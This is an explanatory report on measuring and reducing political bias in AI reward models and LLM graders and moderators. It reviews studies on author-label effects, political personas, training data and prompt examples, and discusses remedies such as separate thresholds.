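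These results don't show a simple lean to the left, even though one of the seven models, UltraRM, leaned left in the study by Fulay and colleagues. The difference may come partly from the measure. Suppose a reward model gives four ordered answers nearly equal scores, so that each gets 25%. A group split 30, 30, 20 and 20% would get an agreement score of 0.93. A group with firmer views, split 70, 20, 10 and 0%, would get only 0.63, and so would a group with the reverse split. A model with no preference would therefore seem to agree most with divided groups and least with those at either extreme.

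Elle points out that opinion questions have no correct answers, so this test can't measure errors either. Another part of the study used questions with correct answers, from a collection designed to reveal stereotypes. In one, a Christian and a Muslim flee a bombing, and the correct answer to "Who planted the bomb?" is "unknown" unless the text says one of them confessed. All seven models were less accurate on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women or Hispanic people. This comes closer to comparing error rates, but it doesn't cover political sides.

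Elle also tried telling the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, but in most cases the models matched the group's opinions better without the instruction. A developer therefore can't count on correcting a lean by describing the desired viewpoint in the prompt. Most of the data date from 2024, however, and newer reward models may follow such instructions better.

### Values inherited from the base model

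Fulay and colleagues did not settle where the lean comes from. One possible source is the base model, the language model that developers build a reward model from. In MIT News' *Study*, Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who did not take part in the research, suggests that language models learn entangled representations, so training one for a particular task can bring out an unrelated bias.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, provide evidence that base models pass on values to the reward models built on them. They studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the scores for words about individual achievement, such as "success",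 with those for words about relationships, such as "love".

Reward models built on Llama ranked achievement words higher, and relationship words lower, than models built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing ever. The difference was moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. Even the Llama models averaged more relationship words than achievement words among their ten highest-scoring answers.

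The same difference appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves gave to such words, before and after the companies trained them to follow instructions. Christian and colleagues then built new reward models on each, using the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap substantially. A reward model built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the other two after that much training.

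This is strong evidence that the choice of base model affects a reward model's values, because the controlled experiments changed only the base. But it doesn't show a political lean. In tests of words connected with moral values, neither family consistently favoured those associated with one side. In Hagendorff's account, liberals emphasise care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight to authority, loyalty and sanctity. On positive prompts, the Llama group ranked words about fairness and authority higher than the Gemma group did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group also ranked the words higher when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so the models may have been reacting to the words rather than ranking the values.

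The base model may still explain part of the lean that Fulay and colleagues found. They argue against this by citing earlier research in which language models leaned further right before fine-tuning than after it. But a base model could write right-leaning text and still associate left-leaning statements with sources that are usually accurate. Training it to reward truth might then strengthen that association. Fulay and colleagues used only Pythia for their truth-trained models, so their results can't separate the effect of the base model from that of the facts. Researchers could test this by training several base models on the same facts and scoring the same political statements with each.

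### What the 2026 tests measure

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to report reward models' error rates by political side. Several recent studies come close.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) covers political values most directly. The researchers built reward models from written criteria with adjustable weights, used them to train three language models, and examined the trained models' answers to 2,000 questions on 25 political topics. Another language model, gpt-5.6-luna, rated whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each answer more, on a scale from −3 to +3. These ratings measure the lean of the trained models' answers, not the reward models' mistakes. Answers rated as unclear also scored zero, so an average near zero doesn't necessarily mean that the answers were balanced.

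Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models on groups defined by race, religion, gender and profession rather than politics. They kept errors separate from preferences, reporting accuracy only where the data included right answers, as in tests of safety and moral norms. Otherwise, they reported only which of two versions the model scored higher. Skywork-8B, one of the leading models, chose sentences that contradicted a stereotype over sentences that repeated it in 49% of pairs, which looks neutral. But the figure was 60% for religion, 57% for race, 42% for profession and 36% for gender. A political audit that reported only an average could similarly miss opposite leans on different topics.

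A high score on RewardBench, the standard benchmark for reward models, did not predict less gender bias, so developers can't assume that a higher-scoring model will treat groups more evenly.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used a design that researchers could adapt to measure errors by side. They tested the effect of length using school maths problems, which have clear right answers. For each problem, they paired a wrong answer with a right answer of similar length, then with a much longer version of the right answer. A model unaffected by length should pick the right answer equally often in both cases. None of the five reward models did. An older one picked the right answer more often when it was long, and several newer ones picked it less often, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for an earlier preference for length. Accuracy also fell,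 by an average of 22.6%, when the right answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

In a political version, researchers could take a factual question, write the right answer in terms typical of each side, and have the model compare each wording with the same wrong answer. If the model picked the right answer less often when it was in side B's terms, the difference would be a gap in error rates. The researchers would need to match the two wordings in length and degree of certainty, because the results of Fein and colleagues show that a difference in either could produce a gap by itself.

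For questions of value, auditors could use the two sides' approval as the standard, as suggested earlier. Stray and colleagues collected 208,152 evaluations of 1,600 AI answers to 200 prompts from Reddit users. Researchers could take pairs of answers where both sides prefer the same one and count how often a reward model prefers the other. They could count separately for each side that the better answer leans towards. This method would leave out pairs on which the two sides disagree, where a lean may have the most effect.

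## Do language models grade one side more harshly?

Schools, companies and researchers also use language models to grade essays, arguments or other models' answers. These models can treat a side unfairly by reacting to who wrote a text or to the position it defends. The evidence that they react to the author is stronger, because a researcher can change an author's name without changing the text.

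### The same statement under different names

Germani and Spitale's attribution test collected 192,000 ratings from four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2, and a model from Mistral. Each model wrote 50 statements on every topic. Each also rated all four models' statements under every author condition, giving its agreement as a percentage.

When the prompt named no author, every judge gave every model's statements an average score above 90%. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence against the popular idea that each company's model has its own politics. The scores do show that the four models resemble one another, but models with a shared political lean would also agree with one another's statements. Despite the high averages, Deepseek gave Grok's statements on Taiwan's sovereignty 56.3%, compared with 91.7% for its own, again with no author named.

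All four judges gave lower ratings when the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China". Deepseek's ratings fell the most, averaging 6.2 points lower than when the author was hidden. On international politics, which covered Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza, ratings fell by 24.4 points with Deepseek, 14.2 with Grok 2 and 2.6 with o3-mini. Mistral's ratings fell by 4.5 points, but that difference was not statistically significant.

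Individual ratings sometimes collapsed.

| Position of the statement | Judge | Rating for "a person" | Rating with a nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan is a sovereign state | Deepseek | 85% | 0% (China) |
| Ukraine is in the right against Russia | Deepseek | 95% | 15% (China) |
| The press should be independent | Deepseek | 95% | 20% (China) |
| Healthcare should be universal and publicly funded | Grok 2 | 95% | 0% (United States) |

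Deepseek's explanation for the first 0% was that a Chinese person should follow the One-China principle, which holds that Taiwan is part of China. Grok's was that the healthcare proposal didn't fit the American system. Germani and Spitale infer that the models judge people against the view of their own government, which the models expect them to share.

If so, the label mainly harms people who dissent from their own country's policy. The other results fit this reading fairly well. On the environment, the Chinese label had no visible effect. On Gaza, it raised Deepseek's ratings by 1.2 points, while an American label lowered them by 1.5. It is less clear whether a Chinese author who defended Beijing's position on Taiwan would get higher ratings, because even Deepseek's statements departed from that position.

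### Why the text can't explain the difference

Each statement appeared under every label, so the quality of the statements can't explain any difference in marks between labels. When a grader marks different essays from each side, one side may get lower marks because its essays are worse.

A language model may give a different rating on a rerun, so chance could have affected any single row of the table. But chance is very unlikely to have moved the average of thousands of ratings by 6 points.

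Like a swap test, this test needs no reference label. If the author's nationality is irrelevant, at least one of the two figures for the same statement about Taiwan, 85% and 0%, is wrong by 42.5 points or more. The study measured agreement with short statements, so it doesn't show how many essays a grader would wrongly fail. A teacher's marking guidelines might also reduce the effect of the author's identity.

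*AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's article about the study, recommends running an evaluation with and without the source, or checking it with a second model. Leaving out the source is safer, because a second model would have been a poor check on the Chinese label. All four judges marked down texts with that label.

### Grading the conclusion instead of the argument

Hiding the author doesn't remove any bias the grader has against the text's conclusion. To test for that bias, researchers need arguments of equal quality for opposite conclusions.

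No published audit appears to sort real student essays by the political position each student took and compare the grader's errors across positions. Audits of student essays have mostly tested other factors. The Hechinger Report describes a Stanford study in which models gave different feedback on identical essays depending on how the prompt described the student. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether writing style affects marks.

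One of the essay studies shows how strictness could produce a gap between sides. When the testing organisation ETS compared GPT-4o's marks with those of human graders, the humans had given 732 perfect scores and GPT-4o gave three. The Hechinger Report suggests that this may have lowered the scores of Asian American students in particular, because many of them had received top marks from humans. A grader that gave no one top marks would similarly lower scores more for whichever political side had written more of the best essays, even if it ignored politics.

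The closest direct test is *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which seven language models marked well-written essays that had the same structure but different conclusions. The essays concerned 100 pieces of misinformation and 100 harmful stereotypes. In the stereotype group, the penalty for the wrong conclusion depended heavily on the model. It was 3.40 points with Gemma-2-9b, 2.76 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.24 with Llama-3.1-8B.

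The researchers found the same tendency when they asked models to rate the persuasiveness of single sentences from 1 to 7. The models gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Human raters gave both sentences a 1 because neither offers any argument. Telling the models to judge only the rhetoric did not remove the difference. In 88% of the cases where a model gave such a sentence a high score, its reasoning included a statement that evidence was missing.

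Giving an argument a lower mark for a false conclusion is reasonable if the marking guidelines reward accuracy, but these models had instructions to ignore accuracy. Zahraei and colleagues also tested the effect of belief separately from truth by inventing a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, about whom nothing is true or false. After they trained a small model on 1,002 documents praising Anvik, its rating for the sentence "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its ratings for some strong arguments against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. The average shifts were smaller, mostly between 1 and 2 points, and the training was intensive. Still, the experiment shows that a belief with no basis in fact can change how a model grades arguments.

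These results concern falsehoods and stereotypes, not political parties. They would carry over to a political dispute to the extent that graders hold beliefs about it. On a topic such as vaccine safety, a grader might mark down one side's essays for their conclusions even when the guidelines cover only writing quality. The penalty could be much smaller on taxation, where the models' beliefs may be weaker.

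Gubelmann and Karray (2025), in *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements*, come closer to politics. They tested whether models could recognise a correct inference when its conclusion favoured the left or the right. Consider an invented pair:

- Every policy that lowers rents helps tenants. Rent control lowers rents. So rent control helps tenants.
- Every policy that shrinks the housing supply harms tenants. Rent control shrinks the housing supply. So rent control harms tenants.

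When arguments for opposing sides both follow logically from their premises, a judge that accepts only one has made an error that people on both sides could recognise, whether or not the premises are true. Gubelmann and Karray tested 16 model configurations on logically equivalent pairs in English and German. The models were generally unreliable and often politically biased, and in English the bias persisted in every setting. This design could give studies of graders a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's politics, which most of them lack.

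Political leaning isn't always the main influence on a verdict, though. For *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues replaced neutral words in German claims with flattering or disparaging ones, which changed a claim's political connotation but not its factual content. When they asked six models whether each claim was true, another factor affected the answers more than political leaning did.

The quality of the texts can also differ by side, particularly if a language model wrote them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) had four models argue both for and against their own prior beliefs. A model judge tended to rate the arguments against those beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If the judge shared the debaters' beliefs, these ratings are the opposite of what Zahraei and colleagues would predict. If it didn't, the ratings could reflect its own beliefs, the quality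 of the arguments, or both. This uncertainty is another reason to have people from both sides rate mirrored arguments first.

### Do graders place the political centre too far left?

*PoliticsBench* used three language models, Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to rate the political lean of other models' answers on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). In a check of these graders, left-leaning answers scored 50.1 on average, right-leaning answers −62.3 and balanced answers 15.5.

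The researchers conclude that the graders place the centre left of zero and "strongly penalize right responses". The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the scale measures lean rather than quality. A score of −62.3 means only that the graders rated the answer as very right-wing. The right-leaning answer may also have been more extreme than the left-leaning one, and a single answer for each position isn't enough to tell.

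The 15.5 may also come from how the scale works. Each grader scores an answer from 0 to 20 on ten traits. The researchers subtract 10 from each score, multiply the result by the trait's weight and add up the ten products. Most of the traits are plausible signs of political values, such as egalitarianism for the left and respect for tradition for the right. But "moral certainty" counts towards the right, with a weight of −1, and "nuanced pragmatism", which includes balancing competing values, counts towards the left, with a weight of 0.875. A balanced answer will usually show little moral certainty and a lot of nuanced pragmatism, so both traits move its score to the left.

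Suppose the graders gave the three control answers these scores on the two traits:

| | Moral certainty | Nuanced pragmatism | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer | 3 | 18 | 14.0 to the left |
| Left-leaning answer | 18 | 5 | 12.4 to the right |
| Right-leaning answer | 18 | 5 | 12.4 to the right |

Without those two traits, the balanced answer would score 1.5, close to the centre, instead of 15.5. The left-leaning answer would score 62.5 and the right-leaning one −49.9, so the left-leaning answer would now look more extreme. The trait scores in the table are invented, but they show that the scale alone could have produced the whole pattern, even if the graders were unbiased.

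The same two traits affect the main results. Of the eight models tested, Grok scored highest on moral certainty (17.9) and lowest on nuanced pragmatism (10.2), while Claude scored 10.0 and 17.8. These differences account for about a third of the 45 points between Claude and Grok on the overall scale. Someone who regards nuance as politically neutral would therefore place the two models less than 45 points apart.

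The researchers propose reversing the scale, so that the left is negative, to test whether the graders favour high numbers. That is worth doing, but it wouldn't address the choice of traits. A better calibration would use many pairs of answers that people from both sides had rated as equally partisan, and would leave certainty and nuance out of the total. To find out whether the graders penalise one side, the researchers would also have to ask the graders to mark the answers for quality.

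### Claude and GPT-5 as graders of even-handedness

Agreement between graders is hard to interpret. In Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed as graders on 92% of samples. The grader sees a model's answers to two opposed requests and decides which is better or whether they are similarly helpful. The test counts "similarly helpful" as even-handed.

Most pairs were even-handed, so two graders could agree often without looking closely. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description of the test, therefore also reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Given their 92% agreement, this implies that two graders who ignored the answers but called pairs even-handed as often as these two did would have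 agreed about 82% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed more closely with Claude Opus 4.1, another Anthropic model (kappa 0.76).

The two companies' graders differed most over Llama 4, which had the lowest score in the main test, at 66%. Anthropic examined the disagreements by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer was polite but evasive, saying only that the issue was complex. GPT-5 also accepted some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one had better evidence or a fuller argument. Claude rejected such pairs. Part of the difference may also arise because Anthropic could see Claude's probability for each verdict but only GPT-5's final choice.

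This looks like a disagreement about what even-handedness requires rather than about politics, but it could still affect one side more. If a model evaded conservative requests more often than liberal ones, a grader that graded evasion leniently would miss much of the unfairness.

The percentage also doesn't show which side a grader favors. Suppose a grader slightly overrated left-leaning answers. It would call some equal pairs unequal, and some pairs equal when the left-leaning answer was slightly worse. These mistakes could cancel out in the total. Reporting how often each side's answer won would help reveal such a lean, particularly if the graders also graded pairs that people from both sides had judged equal.

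Claude showed little sign of favouring Anthropic's own models. Anthropic reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 96% for Grok 4, slightly above the 95% and 94% for its two models.

### What agreement between graders can prove

Suppose two graders each wrongly fail 5% of side A's good essays and 20% of side B's, a gap of 15 percentage points. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 90.5% of side A's good essays and 68% of side B's, so a reader can at least see that the graders have difficulty with side B's essays. If both graders always fail the same essays, they will agree on 100% for both sides, though the gap in their error rates is the same. Agreement is therefore highest when the second grader adds no information. A later section covers why models' errors overlap.

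Agreement between graders can still rule out mistakes peculiar to one grader, such as careless reading or a preference for its own developer's models. To test for a shared lean, auditors need a check whose result would differ if the lean existed.

Abboud and colleagues ran such a check in their study of invented wars by hiding the countries' names from their main grader, Claude Opus 4.5, in some of the pairs. Hiding the names lowered the scores for countries in conflict or tension by only 0.20 points more than the scores for fictional countries. The smallest difference for any model between real disputes and the comparison pairs was 0.50 points, so a grader bias of 0.20 points could not explain the main finding. Some answers may have contained other clues to the countries' identities, but the scenarios used generic place names, which made guessing harder.

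The second judge, the Chinese model GLM-4.7, scored the seven models 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude did on the 15-point scale, but ranked them almost identically (a correlation of 0.93). The study's rankings are therefore more trustworthy than its absolute scores.

Abboud and colleagues also had two people score 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. On the half drawn at random, the two people's agreement with each other, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.81, while Claude's agreement with them was 0.69 and GLM's was 0.66. The judges were less reliable on the pairs chosen because they were likely to cause disagreement, where a lean would matter most. With those pairs included, Claude's agreement across all 50 fell to 0.50 and GLM's to 0.33, while the two people's fell only to 0.75.

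### Judges with different politics

Another approach is to choose judges that should lean in different directions. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* used four models to rate 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government. Each pair had one article from Wikipedia and one from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. The ratings ran from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour.

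| Judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 15% |
| Grok 4 | 70% | 66% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 87% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90% | 84% |

The judges differed widely in strictness, and all four gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles. Claude rated most articles in both encyclopedias as slanted, while DeepSeek rated hardly any that way, so the result of an audit with a single judge would have depended heavily on which model it used. Yet all four rated Wikipedia as the more neutral encyclopedia. Grok's rating is the most informative, because a preference for its own writing would have favored the other one.

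The comparison is also fairly well protected against a judge's opinion of a particular politician. If Claude rated every article about a right-wing minister as more favourable than it was, the error would largely cancel out when the researchers subtracted one encyclopedia's rating from the other's. But a judge could still treat praise of right-wing politicians as bias and similar praise of left-wing ones as fact. That would matter for the study's finding that Grokipedia favours politicians on the economic right, because Grokipedia's articles were more often favourable in the first place.

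The panel was probably not diverse enough to rule this out. The researchers cite evidence that Claude and DeepSeek lean left and that Mistral is centrist by default. Some tests place Grok on the right, while others place it among the left-leaning majority. If the latter are correct, the panel had no right-leaning member. The researchers did not compare the models' ratings with human ones, so the most useful addition would be a sample of articles rated by people on the left and right.

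## What causes the gap between sides, and what narrows it?

An AI judge can become biased toward one side through its training text, later safety training, its instructions, or worked examples in its prompt. Experiments on training text and instructions have measured how a judge's mistakes shift from one target group to another. The evidence on safety training and worked examples mostly concerns overall accuracy or strictness.

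### Training text

The classic experiment on the effect of training text used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained four copies of the model, one each on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums. They first removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful. They then trained every copy on the same labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation, so the copies differed only in the partisan text.

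The four copies' overall scores barely differed. On one hate speech dataset, their balanced accuracy, which weights hateful and acceptable texts equally, ranged from 88.3% to 88.8%. Their scores by target group varied more.

| Target of the text | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
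| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Both copies trained on left-leaning text did better on Black and LGBTQ+ targets, and both copies trained on right-leaning text did better on white targets. Feng and colleagues describe the same pattern for men, but the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit had the lowest score for that group. Most of the differences are under 2 points. The table gives only one score per group, so it can't show whether a copy missed more abuse or wrongly flagged more acceptable posts.

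The misinformation test is closer to measuring a political side gap. Copies trained on left-leaning text were stricter with false claims from right-leaning outlets and missed more false claims from outlets such as CNN and *The New York Times*. Copies trained on right-leaning text did the reverse. For example, both right-trained copies accepted a false item about Donald Trump's claims of record crime, while both left-trained copies accepted a false item quoting Bernie Sanders on water bills in Flint.

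This is good evidence that partisan text can cause such a gap, but RoBERTa is far smaller than today's judges, which usually follow written instructions instead of learning each task from labelled examples. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) later examined the training data of newer models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 3 to 1 on average across several collections, and by about 6 to 1 in one collection used for later training. Political documents made up only about 5% of the text in the collections used for initial training.

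If the effect that Feng and colleagues found carries over to larger models, this imbalance would tend to make judges more lenient towards the left's falsehoods. A count of documents can't establish that, because later training may change a model's lean, and a model can also learn about one side's arguments from the other side's criticism of them. The imbalance may also affect judges indirectly, since reward models retain some of the values of the base models they are built on.

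Balancing the training text would take a lot of work, and its effect is uncertain. In most of the experiments by Feng and colleagues, partisan text moved a model's questionnaire answers only slightly, and more text and longer training did not push the answers to the extremes. They also warn that filtering political text could amount to censorship and exclude some people's views.

### Safety training

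After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests and avoid abusive language. Some people expect models without this training to judge more neutrally. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) tested that idea by comparing how well heavily safety-trained and "uncensored" models detect hate speech.

The safety-trained models were more accurate, at 69.0% against 64.1%. They were also harder to influence with political personas (instructions to answer as someone with particular views). An earlier version, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025), had put the safety-trained models' accuracy at 78.7% and called safety training a "strong ideological anchor". The published version more cautiously attributes the differences to censorship as companies deploy it, rather than to safety training alone.

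That caution is sensible because publicly available models can differ in many ways besides their safety training. To isolate the effect of that training, researchers would need to compare copies of the same model with and without it.

A model can resist personas without being neutral. If it missed 40% of attacks on one side and 20% of attacks on the other under every persona, it would be perfectly resistant and still have a large gap. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found large differences in performance between target groups, so safety training evidently doesn't guarantee equal protection. Resistance to personas may still be useful where a platform lets users or local moderators write part of the judge's instructions.

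### Political personas

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* shows how much such instructions can matter. The researchers had each model answer a political questionnaire under 200,000 invented personas, then tested its moderation using 400 of the most extreme.

On 10,000 general texts, the personas hardly affected accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B was right 78.0% of the time without a persona and 78.3% with one, averaged over personas from all four corners of the political map. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 80.8% and 81.3%. A developer who checked only these averages would have concluded that the personas were harmless.

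The researchers then used 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all labeled as hateful. They report the share of posts that each model flagged, and in this case those shares do reveal errors, because any post a model didn't flag was a false negative.

| Model and persona | Attacks on Democrats caught | Attacks on Republicans caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, left | 64.9% | 55.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, right | 49.0% | 68.0% |
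| Qwen2.5-32B, left | 49.8% | 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, right | 44.4% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, left | 54.8% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, right | 41.5% | 40.6% |

When Llama-3.1-70B was given left-wing personas, its detection rate was 9.4 percentage points higher for attacks on Democrats than for attacks on Republicans. With right-wing personas, the rate was 19 points lower for attacks on Democrats. The attacks on one party may have been harder to recognise, so neither figure alone shows bias. But the model judged the same posts each time, so the personas must have caused the 28-point swing. The same pattern held for liberals and conservatives, and for posts about left-wingers and right-wingers in general.

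In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the personas mainly changed overall strictness, and the difference between the parties moved by less than 3 points. *SUBDATA* (Bernardelle, Fröhling and colleagues, 2024) found the same in three models of similar size, including Llama-3.1-8B. Left-wing personas flagged more statements about all ten demographic groups studied, even white people, men and Christians, whom the researchers had expected right-wing personas to protect more. Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that small models may be unable to adopt a persona's views in enough detail to favour particular groups.

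If so, a more capable judge could be easier to make partisan. Other results from the persona experiment also suggest this. Llama-3.1-70B gave different verdicts under different personas on 96% of the political posts, compared with 84% for the 8B model. The larger model's verdicts also differed more between political camps, relative to the variation within each camp. But the study compared only a few models, and Qwen2.5-32B belongs to a different family, so the effect of size remains uncertain.

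All of the test's political posts were hateful, so the test couldn't measure false positives. A judge that catches more attacks on Republicans when given a right-wing persona may also remove more legitimate criticism of them. If so, the persona has made the judge more likely to flag posts about Republicans without making it better at telling abuse from criticism.

Few platforms would tell a moderator to think like an extreme partisan, so ordinary instructions would probably cause a smaller swing. More realistically, a forum might cause a swing by describing its members' politics in the judge's instructions to help it interpret their jokes. The forum could check for this by running the judge on the same labelled posts with and without the description.

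### Worked examples in the prompt

Developers often put a few examples with the correct verdicts in a judge's prompt. The model may learn things from these examples that they didn't intend, such as how often to say yes. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) studied this in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*. They had Llama-3.1-8B decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer, and varied how many of the four examples in its prompt had the verdict "accept". They compared the judge's verdicts on 200 answers with those of two human annotators, using another language model to settle disagreements.

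The study is about strictness rather than political sides, and it uses the graders' convention for false positives and false negatives. The table gives error rates under the moderation convention, calculated from the published counts for one of the two collections.

| Verdicts in the four examples | Answers accepted | False positives (good answers rejected) | False negatives (bad answers accepted) |
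|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 27% | 38% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (first set) | 55.5% | 37% | 46% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (second set) | 55.0% | 32% | 38% |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 6% | 76% |

The human consensus accepted 56.5% of the answers. With mostly accepted examples, the judge accepted 29.5 percentage points more than the humans did, but with mostly rejected examples it stayed close to the human figure. On the second collection, mostly accepted examples put the judge 19.5 points above the human consensus, and mostly rejected examples again caused no drop. The judge rated the same answers whichever examples it was given, so their quality can't explain the increase.

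Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers, so examples of acceptance strengthened that tendency while examples of rejection only cancelled it. Their figures give little support to this explanation, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the humans did in three of four cases. They did not record the probabilities behind each verdict, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

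The jump is also less certain than its size suggests, because only one set of examples had three acceptances, and that set had a different mix of question types from the others. Tests with a single example support the direction of the effect, but the differences were only 5 to 7 points. The researchers did not test whether a stronger imbalance towards rejection, such as four rejected examples, would make the judge stricter.

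This could cause a gap between political sides only if the judge associated the verdicts in its examples with a side. Suppose a moderation prompt contains four examples, two insults to Republicans that the platform removed and two criticisms of Democrats that it allowed. The two verdicts are equally common, but each appears with only one party. The judge might learn to remove posts about Republicans, or it might correctly learn to distinguish insults from criticism. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test this, but a swap test would show which it had learned.

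### Balanced examples and even-handed instructions

The obvious remedy is to balance the examples in the prompt, which takes almost no effort. For contested questions, the examples have to be balanced within each side. A prompt about two parties needs at least four examples, one acceptable post and one violation for each party, and preferably several different sets.

Using different sets of examples is worthwhile because a single choice can have a large effect. When Ahmad and colleagues used one example at a time, the share of answers accepted on the first collection ranged from 53% to 71% across five examples. The examples also affected the model writing the answers, so the judge doesn't account for the whole range. Averaging over several sets would still prevent one odd example from determining an audit's result.

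Balanced examples correct the acceptance rate but don't make individual verdicts reliable. In the table, the judge with the first balanced set accepted about the right number of answers only because it wrongly accepted about as many as it wrongly rejected. Across all the prompts, the judge's agreement with humans (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.17 and 0.36, compared with about 0.69 between the two annotators.

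Developers can also instruct a model to be even-handed. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's public instruction of this kind on Claude models writing about politics. The models' tone towards the two sides became more similar, but their answers became less helpful by about the same amount, so there was no net gain. A moderator that became more cautious in this way might flag fewer posts from both sides, narrowing the gap in false positives but letting more abuse through.

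### Hiding the source

Removing the author's name stops a judge from marking down a text because of its stated author. This is the easiest remedy, and it follows directly from the attribution tests, in which a nationality label alone changed the ratings. It can't help when a judge reacts to the content of the text.

A text can also reveal its author's group without a name. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested how explicit and implicit markers of a speaker's ethnicity affect hate-speech detection. Political slang could similarly be an implicit marker of an author's side. A developer could have another model rewrite every post in neutral language, but this might remove the insult the judge is supposed to find, or soften one side's posts more than the other's.

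Hiding the author's identity can also create errors. Members of a group sometimes use a slur for themselves that would be abusive from an outsider. A judge that doesn't know who wrote the post has to treat both uses alike, so it will either remove the member's post or allow the outsider's. Hiding the author therefore suits essay grading better than moderation, where the meaning of a post more often depends on who wrote it.

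### A separate threshold for each side

Developers can change how they use the judge's scores without changing the judge itself. In the earlier example of shifted scores, the judge scored side A's posts 10 points too high on a 100-point scale, whether or not they broke the rules. The first two rows below repeat the results for a shared threshold of 50 and for a separate threshold of 60 for side A. Side B's threshold is 50 in every row, and its false-positive and false-negative rates are 9% each.

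| Situation | Side A's false positives | Side A's false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold of 50 | 25% | 2% |
| Threshold of 60 for side A | 9% | 9% |
| Threshold of 60 for side A, after an update removes the shift | 2% | 25% |

The separate threshold closes both gaps without retraining, but it deliberately treats the two sides differently. If a post from each side scores 55, the platform removes side B's and leaves side A's up. Side B's supporters would reasonably ask why their posts have to meet a stricter standard.

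Defenders of the separate threshold can argue that a post from side A that scores 55 is only as abusive as a post from side B that scores 45, so a shared threshold already treats the sides differently, only less visibly. This is true only if the reference labels are right. Side B may object that side A's posts are more abusive and that lenient labellers missed it. If so, the 10-point difference is accurate, and the separate threshold excuses side A's violations. Auditors could check whether the difference remains under labels from side B's supporters, but if it doesn't, no calculation will settle the dispute.

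The remedy can also be unfair to individuals. If side A's slang causes the shift, members of side A who never use the slang don't have inflated scores. They would still get the higher threshold, so they could be more abusive than anyone on side B before reaching it. A side B supporter who uses the slang would get inflated scores and the lower threshold. Correcting how the judge scores the slang would treat all of these people more fairly than setting thresholds by their politics.

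A platform that set thresholds by speaker would also have to decide which side each user is on. Many users are on neither side, and others could pretend to be on the side with the higher threshold. Setting thresholds by target is more practical because the target is usually named in the text, but the objection about deliberate differences still applies.

A separate threshold needs regular checking. If the developer released a new version of the judge without the shift and nobody changed the threshold, the platform would miss a quarter of side A's violations and 9% of side B's (last row of the table). The threshold meant to protect side A from unfair removals would then give it an unfair advantage.

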